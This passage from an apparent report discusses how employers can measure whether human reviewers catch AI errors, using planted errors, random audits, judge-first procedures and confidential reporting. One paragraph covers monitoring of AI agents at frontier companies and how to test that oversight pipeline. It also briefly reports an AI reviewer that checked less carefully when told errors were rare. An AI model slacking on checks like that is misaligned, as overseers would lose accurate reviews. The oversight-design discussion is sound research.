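The result is even more sensitive to w. If the clerks override 7% of correct recommendations, the same figures give an error rate of about 5%, which would mean the update worked after all. To measure w to within one percentage point, the overseer would need about 1,800 planted cases with correct recommendations, nearly as many cases as the office handles in a year. Gan and Gan also find that these planted cases contribute most of the uncertainty when needless overrides are rare. In their example, raising the number of these cases from 100 to 400 cuts the standard error of the reviewers' measured ability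 from about 0.25 to 0.16.

It takes less work to have an expert check the office's 155 real overrides. If 70 were appropriate, clerks caught a real error in 3.5% of all cases. If they catch 23.3% of errors, the error rate is 3.5% divided by 23.3%, or 15% again. This calculation doesn't use w, and the uncertainty about the catch rate puts the answer between about 10% and 24%.

The overseer shouldn't ignore needless overrides. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* corrects for the catch rate alone, because reviewers in its model never change a correct answer. For this job centre, dividing 7.75% by 23.3% would give an error rate of 33%, more than double the true rate.

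The Rogan–Gladen correction becomes unreliable as c approaches w. Suppose the clerks catch only five of the 60 planted errors and the override rate is 5.5%. The formula still gives 15%, but the interval for the catch rate now runs from about 4% to 18%, which includes w, so the error rate could be anything from about 4% to 100%. The test is still useful because it shows that the clerks let through roughly nine errors in ten.

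### Fake weapons in real luggage

Many countries require airports to test security screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener is then told whether she found it. She has no recommendation to override, so the test resembles planting a danger that did not set off an alarm.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the projected threats. At many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

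The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images and found that about a third looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others were in places no terrorist would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase. Since unrealistic threats should generally be easier to find, the 88% hit rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. But screeners who do better on projected threats also do better in certification tests, so the hit rate is still useful for comparing them.

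An overseer also has to collect the results. In *Aviation Security*, testimony to senators for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Grover (2016) said that some airports had not reported screeners' threat-projection results between 2009 and 2014. GAO attributed the gaps to incompatible software and the lack of an automatic upload. The Transportation Security Administration also sent role players through checkpoints with prohibited items, which is one way to plant cases when staff deal with people in person. Tests by an independent contractor indicated that the agency's own figures from these exercises probably overstated screeners' performance.

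Planting threats may also change how well people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* covers experiments in which people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. Planting more threats might therefore help screeners find real ones.

The evidence for this is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes three earlier studies that gave people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. People became readier to report a target in all three studies, but they became better at telling targets from harmless images in only two, one with baggage screeners and one with specialists who check cell samples for cervical cancer.

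Chen and Howe then ran two laboratory experiments in which planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people read each image. The planted targets seemed to increase both hits and false alarms, with no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell images with a target from those without one.

Frequent planting may therefore raise both c and w. The correction still works if the overseer measures r, c and w over the same period. But the override rate could jump when planting begins, even though the system hasn't changed.

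### Planted cases in medicine

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, six of whom later read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| | Normal work | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
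| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in healthy cases flagged could be. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to the rarity of cancer in normal work, where only about 1% of cases had cancer, even counting the planted ones. The laboratory also differed in other ways. For example, the radiologists there knew they were in a study.

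An employer could adapt this design to test the effect of an adherence target. Reviewers would see planted errors in their normal work, then similar ones in a session where nobody counts their overrides. A much higher catch rate in the session would suggest that they can recognise errors but leave them uncorrected at work. To separate the target's effect from those of workload and the rarity of errors, the employer would need to run the same comparison in an office that has no target.

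The mammography results also show how little planted cases reveal about a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of an AI's errors and needlessly override 20% of its correct recommendations. If the AI is wrong in three cases per 1,000, they override 20.15% of its recommendations, and if its error rate doubles, they override 20.3%. Fifty planted cases with correct recommendations would be far too few to measure the rate of needless overrides precisely enough to detect that 0.15-point rise, but 50 planted errors would still show that reviewers miss about three in ten errors.

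More recent tests have used AI output. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical reference service epocrates reports that doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors did not adequately address the errors.

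Doctors changed something in 55% to 65% of the erroneous drafts, but only a quarter to a third of the doctors corrected the error properly. Many therefore seem to have edited a draft and left the mistake in it. Counting every logged edit as an override would make the catch rate look about twice as high as it was.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten mammograms, to establish trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Nobody penalised these doctors for disagreeing, so if a company with an adherence target has a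 low catch rate, the target is not necessarily the cause.

Planting errors tests reviewers better than asking them how carefully they check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault.

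AI companies could use planted errors to test how they review their own AI agents. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that people at these companies review only a small part of what the agents do, usually after other AI agents have made a first pass. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. Errors planted among those 50 records would test the human reviewers. To test the whole process, including the monitors and the software that decides what people see, the company would need to plant errors in the agents' original work.

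### Errors that are too easy or too familiar

If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low. Suppose the job centre's clerks catch 23.3% of planted errors but only 15% of real ones. The true error rate would then be 27.5% rather than the estimated 15%.

Errors that are hard to detect take work to create. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors that researchers planted in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them. To make subtler errors, the researchers had to not only insert mistakes but also delete information whose absence a careful reader would notice. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) plants errors at three levels of severity, but warns that they may not match the natural mix of errors.

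An overseer could start by planting mistakes the system has really made. These tend to be easier to notice, since someone has already found them, so she should add subtler ones. She should also plant some errors in recommendations that the system presents with high confidence, because Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction is confident. Even then, as Gan and Gan note, the test measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of error it includes. But even if the planted errors are too easy, a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 23% is still a clear warning, as long as the errors are equally easy every year.

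Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases. Suppose clerks can identify 30% of them, perhaps from an odd reference number, and override every wrong recommendation in those cases. If they catch 23.3% of the other planted errors, the same share as for real errors, their measured catch rate will be about 46%. The corrected error rate will then be about 7%, when the true rate is 15%.

Planting cases sparingly helps keep reviewers from recognizing them. The radiologists in the hospital study saw an average of eight planted mammograms each, and none reported noticing that a case was out of place. The overseer could also ask reviewers to guess which of their recent cases were planted. If they guess much better than chance, she needs to make new ones.

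### Deceiving staff and risking harm

Staff may reasonably resent being tested in secret, especially where managers already punish overrides. The employer can tell them that it plants cases, and roughly how often, without revealing which ones. All 14 radiologists in the hospital study had given written consent. The system identified a planted mammogram only if a radiologist tried to enter a final abnormal report on it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment with AI help for people reporting illegal posts, misled some participants with planted AI errors and explained the deception afterwards.

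Telling staff about the test may change how carefully they work, particularly if they learn how common errors are. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer checking financial drafts, 30% of which contained an error. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. People may not respond the same way, but an employer that announces an error rate should expect the announcement to affect c and w.

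Staff also have reason to worry about how the employer will use the results. A clerk who catches 60% of errors on average will catch four or fewer out of ten planted errors about one time in six. Punishing her for that score would be unfair, and it would give every clerk a reason to override more recommendations, right or wrong. Results for a whole office are more reliable and less threatening. The employer should also look for the cause of a low score before it blames anyone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that error detection depends not only on reviewers' ability but also on how detectable the errors are and how effectively people can intervene.

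The most serious objection is that a planted error could hurt someone if a reviewer misses it. At the hospital, the mammograms carried fictitious names and identity numbers, and the researchers prevented them from being officially interpreted. A job centre could use copies of old files and stop any decision from reaching a real jobseeker. Changing the advice on a live case is much riskier, because the safeguard might fail. Planted cases also take time away from real ones, so urgent services should add them slowly or test reviewers in simulations.

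### Paying people to stay attentive

Even reviewers who are free to disagree need a reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that motivating people to stay attentive costs more as AI becomes more reliable. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says an organisation may then rationally delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

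Suppose a thorough check always finds any error and takes effort that the reviewer values at £1. The employer pays a bonus for each correct final decision. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least £10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least £100, and the employer pays it in almost every case. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that the employer's cost grows without limit as errors become rarer, even under more elaborate schemes that pay for accuracy.

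The paper's solution is to pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of cases contain a planted error, a £20 bonus makes a £1 check worthwhile. The employer pays an average of £1 per case, however rarely the AI makes real mistakes. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted cases, or they will check only those.

If reviewers can only accept or reject, someone who rejects everything would collect every bonus without checking anything. The employer could prevent this by also planting correct recommendations and deducting money when reviewers reject them. The paper doesn't address this problem, and its experiments rely on assumptions about how reviewers respond to pay instead of testing this on people.

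Planted errors therefore solve the incentive problem in theory, but checking still costs money. At an error rate of 1%, reviewers do £100 worth of checking for every real error they find, and at 0.1% they do £1,000 worth. If a missed error costs the organisation £200, checking everything is worthwhile at the 1% rate but not at 0.1%. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in their setting was to automate cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. An organisation that did this would still need a way to find the AI's confident mistakes, because nobody would be there to override them.

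## Ways to measure quality that do not depend on recorded overrides

Planted cases measure how well reviewers catch errors, but the overseer still has to estimate the system's error rate from the override rate. She can avoid that step by having experts check the system's real output.

### Auditing a random sample

In a random audit, experts recheck a random sample of the recommendations that reviewers accepted. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If 1% of all accepted recommendations were wrong, a sample that size would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). The overseer can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted recommendations is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n when n checks find no errors, so bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks without an error.

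One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the overseer would need about 473 checks in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1%. She should choose the sample size beforehand, because stopping as soon as the figures look good would make the limit too low.

A random audit could have shown whether the software update at the job centre worked. After the update, clerks accepted 1,845 of the algorithm's 2,000 categories. If the update worked, 40 of the accepted categories were wrong, and auditors checking a random 300 of them would have found six or seven errors. If it had no effect, 230 were wrong, and the auditors would have found about 37.

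To get the error rate for all recommendations, the overseer adds the errors that clerks corrected. If m is the share of accepted recommendations that were wrong, and a is the share of overrides that were appropriate, then:

e = (1 − r)·m + r·a

With 37 errors in the sample and 70 appropriate overrides out of 155, the estimated error rate is about 15%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 19%. The estimate from 60 planted errors and the same review of overrides had a wider range, from 10% to 24%. The audit takes more work, though. At half an hour each, 300 checks would occupy a specialist for about a month.

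The US health department's inspector general used a similar method on Medicare Advantage denials, and found that a far smaller share were wrong than the success rate of appeals suggested. Checking a sample also gives experts more time for each case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

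The EDPS warns that sampling usually finds errors after they have done harm, and does nothing for people whose cases are not sampled. It suggests checking more of the cases that are high-risk or on which the system has low confidence. The overseer then has to weight the results by each group's share of all cases. Suppose the system has low confidence in 100 of 1,000 cases. Experts check 50 of those and find 15 errors, then check 90 of the other 900 and find two. They found errors in 12% of the cases they checked, but the weighted error rate for all 1,000 is 5%.

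An employer can manipulate an audit by choosing friendly auditors or tidying the files beforehand. An outside body should therefore draw the sample after the decisions are final. The auditors should not see the system's recommendation, since they are as prone to automation bias as anyone else. They also need accurate files. If a clerk changed a jobseeker's answers to get the category she wanted, as some did in Poland, the auditors would need the original answers.

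Experts also make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 2% of correct recommendations, a perfect system will appear to have a 2% error rate. Using several experts per case, as the hospital studies did, reduces this problem but costs more.

Random audits work under an adherence target because they don't depend on anyone objecting to the AI's output. Under a usage mandate, auditors need to exclude queries made only to raise usage, such as the repeated and off-task ones at the Chinese medical-device company, because nobody cares whether those answers are good.

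### Judgement first

In the judge-advisor system, a procedure often used in research on advice, a person records an answer, sees an adviser's answer, then records a final one. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) applied the procedure with AI as the adviser. At work, it would log disagreement with the AI before anyone had to override it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends the procedure for people who supervise AI agents, partly because it leaves a record that auditors can analyse.

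The share of cases in which the first answer differs from the AI's (d) is not the AI's error rate, because the reviewer may be the one who is wrong. Let q be the share of first answers that are wrong. When the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so d cannot exceed e + q. When the AI is wrong, either the reviewer disagrees with it or she is wrong too, so e cannot exceed d + q. Together, these give a range:

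d − q ≤ e ≤ d + q

If clerks disagree with the algorithm in 22% of cases and are wrong in 10%, the algorithm's error rate is between 12% and 32%. The overseer can estimate the clerks' error rate by having experts check a sample of their first answers. The range is narrower when clerks make fewer errors.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order of work on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of the final diagnoses in the first group agreed with it, compared with 65% in the second. The second group revised only about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's.

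Their first answers differed from the AI's on roughly 12% of findings. The AI was wrong on 6% of findings and the radiologists who judged first on 10%, measured against the majority view of a larger panel of radiologists. An overseer who took the disagreement rate for the AI's error rate would have thought the AI was wrong twice as often as it was. The formula would have given her a range of about 2% to 22%, which includes the correct 6% but is too wide to be very helpful.

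Judging first can also protect people from bad advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI advice, after seeing it or without any. When the advice was misleading, the odds that trainees would copy it completely were about 60% lower if they had judged first. When it was good, the two groups that saw advice did not differ significantly in accuracy, although the study was too small to rule out that judging first reduced accuracy.

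Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice does not always improve their final decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three methods of making people think before accepting AI advice all failed to reduce its biasing effect. But first answers could still be useful to an employer who mainly wants a record of disagreement.

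#### The cost in time

Fogliato and colleagues found no measurable increase in time, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds an image. But they could have missed a modest difference, because they studied so few radiologists and the radiologists' speeds varied widely.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 American doctors. They spent an average of 688 seconds a case when they judged first and 631 when the AI went first, a difference that could be due to chance. However, six of the 43 doctors meant to judge first did not follow the instructions on every case, for example by not giving the AI their own answers. Without those six, the judge-first average rose to 723 seconds, about 15% longer than in the AI-first group, a statistically significant difference.

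Radiologists looking for lung nodules on CT scans took about 78 seconds longer per case when they saw the AI's marks only after their own reading, according to *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review that pooled several studies. The increase was not statistically significant. An earlier review, *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment*, found that reading first raised the share of nodules radiologists detected by about two percentage points, but described this approach as less practical because of radiologists' full schedules.

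If judging first added 15% to a ten-minute case, the job centre would need 50 extra hours for 2,000 jobseekers. The employer could cut this to five hours by asking for a first answer in only a random tenth of cases.

#### Keeping the two answers independent

The AI also has to answer without seeing the reviewer's judgement. In Everett and colleagues' trial, some doctors judged the case first, then pasted their answers into a chatbot instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the chatbot's answer still included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the chatbot answered first.

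Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on published medical cases. After a model saw an expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which it listed at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. If the doctor's list lacked the right diagnosis, models became less likely to include it. A log of such answers would overstate how often doctors and the AI agreed, and some of that agreement would be on the wrong diagnosis.

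Breast-screening researchers have kept radiologists' judgments separate from the AI's by using AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, so the disagreement was recorded without an override.

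#### How staff can defeat it

Asking staff to record their own judgement before they see the AI's output fails if they guess that output. A clerk who has seen the algorithm categorise thousands of people may know that it nearly always puts unemployed people over 55 in the third category. If her manager rewards agreement, she can enter "third" as her own view. The remaining disagreements will then mostly be her wrong guesses, so they reflect how predictable the algorithm is rather than how good it is. She could also enter the same placeholder every time to save effort.

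A target that counts only final answers puts less pressure on the clerk's first answers, but she may still worry about them. If she writes that a jobseeker belongs in the second category and then accepts the third, she has left written evidence that she let through what she thought was an error. She needs an assurance that nobody will use it against her.

### Withholding the AI at random

An employer can also handle some randomly chosen cases without the AI and compare outcomes for people in the two groups. This measures the effect of the whole arrangement, including the pressure on staff. If staff always followed a harmful system's recommendations, the override rate would be zero, but people in the AI group would still do worse.

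The largest example of this in cancer screening is a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect but doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

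| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction, but it could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand to consider the AI no worse than standard reading if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did so. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

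Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have surfaced after the two years, in which case finding them early may have helped. Others might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial did not need override records to show this. But an overseer cannot learn from it how often the AI was wrong, or how much of the result came from the AI's highlighting and how much from its choice of how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

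This design needs many more participants when the outcome is rare. Researchers would need roughly 1.1 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Finding work is common, so a job centre would need only about 2,400 jobseekers in each group to detect a rise from 40% to 44% in the share who have a job after six months.

Staff can undermine the comparison by steering difficult cases into one group or by using another AI tool on cases that are meant to have none. Software should assign the cases, and the employer should check whether staff are using other AI tools. The comparison must also measure an outcome that the adherence target does not directly control. At NaviHealth, for example, this could be how well patients recovered, but not how many days the insurer paid for.

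The comparison also becomes harder to interpret once staff have relied on AI for a long time. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study in which doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may explain the fall. But if staff lose skills, an AI could look good next to their unaided work even if patients were better off before clinics adopted it. Employers should therefore start withholding AI from some cases as soon as they introduce it.

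Withholding the AI at random requires an exemption from a strict usage mandate and genuine doubt about whether the AI helps. Without that doubt, the employer would knowingly be giving some people worse treatment. The doubt can be reasonable even when experts feel sure, as the near-block on drug orders in Philadelphia showed.

### Making it safe to object

An employer can also try to make override and usage data informative again by removing the reasons to distort them. The simplest step is to keep both out of individual appraisals. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers can reuse data meant for monitoring oversight to judge employees' performance, and recommend dropping targets that discourage scrutiny.

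A written promise may not be enough, since staff may still suspect that managers look at the figures, as some did at Amazon. A separate team could hold the individual records and give managers figures only for groups of, say, ten or more, since a manager of three clerks could guess who made the month's only override. Managers then could not use the data to identify a careless reviewer, and would have to look at her work instead.

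The employer can also promise not to punish good-faith overrides, meaning those the reviewer can justify from what she knew at the time, even if they later prove wrong. In the earlier threshold example, a penalty of 15 for a wrong override raised a clerk's threshold from 20% to 80%. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that management will break its promise, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and her threshold to about 38%, which removes much of the distortion even though she doesn't fully trust the promise.

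Staff could abuse this protection by overriding recommendations that create work for them, as some Alibaba packers may have done with box sizes. To limit this, the employer could ask for reasons for a random sample of overrides rather than all of them. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that governments should make sure officials can use their override rights in practice. In the threshold model, protecting overrides should help, but none of the experiments or cases covered so far tests this directly.

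### A standing right to opt out

A standing right to opt out lets employees stop using the system, for one task or altogether, without asking permission. It makes usage voluntary again, so a drop in use is some evidence of dissatisfaction. An employer could introduce it when a temporary quota ends.

However, people sometimes make little use of a good system. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 80 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In half the trials they saw the AI's answer automatically, and in the other half they had to ask for it. They asked only 26.5% of the time, although the AI was right in 92.5% of cases. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. They presumably asked when they were unsure, so how often they asked may have depended more on the difficulty of the photographs than on the quality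 of the AI.

The overseer also loses the overrides of sceptics who opt out. Some people will opt out because they dislike change. A short, optional question about the reason would help her distinguish them from the sceptics, and a concentration of opt-outs in one type of task would suggest where to audit.

### Confidential reporting

Some employees will not report problems to their employer, whatever it promises, so they need someone else to tell. American aviation workers have been able to report to someone outside their company since the 1970s. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

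The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the programme since 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others report hazards and mistakes to NASA, which removes names and other identifying details, then shares what it learns.

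People who report also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The case did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it.

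The FAA also may not use the reports themselves as evidence for punishment, except those about accidents or crimes.

An employer that copied these rules exactly would leave overrides unprotected, because an override is always deliberate. The immunity should cover any decision made in good faith. It should also cover a clerk who reports that she accepted a recommendation she believed was wrong, because the overseer most needs to hear about those cases under an adherence target.

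A confidential reporting system needs an independent host and analysts who know the work. Someone could misuse it by reporting their own carelessness to escape punishment, though the deadline and the five-year condition make this harder. In a small office, the details of a case may reveal who reported it even without a name.

Reports like these show what kinds of things go wrong, but NASA warns that they are voluntary and that their number cannot measure how common a problem is. If a job centre received five reports one year and 50 the next, the algorithm might have got worse, or clerks might have started to trust the reporting scheme. It is also hard to tell how many accidents the aviation reporting system has prevented, because it covers the whole country and so has no comparison group.

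### What survives each kind of pressure

| Design | Under a usage mandate | Under an adherence target |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Works if auditors leave out padding | Works if the files are accurate and auditors cannot see the AI's answer |
| Judgement first | Works if staff take the first answer seriously | Fails if staff guess what the AI will say |
| Random withholding | Needs an exemption for some cases | Works if the target does not control the outcome |
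| Keeping data out of appraisals | Removes the reason to pad, but nobody can then enforce an individual quota | Rules out individual targets |
| Protecting good-faith overrides | Keeps the override rate informative | Works only if protected overrides do not count against the target |
| Right to opt out | Ends the mandate for those who use it | Shows who avoids the system, but those who stay still cannot object freely |
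| Confidential reports | Show types of fault, not how common they are | The same, if immunity covers deliberate overrides |

Combining a random audit with judgement first can also help explain why errors get through. Suppose the job centre's audit finds 37 errors among 300 accepted categories. In nine of them, the clerk's first answer was also wrong, and more training or time might help. In the other 28, the clerk's first answer was right, and she gave it up either because the algorithm persuaded her or because she was afraid to disagree. If clerks give up right answers much less often in an office without an adherence target, the target is probably part of the cause.
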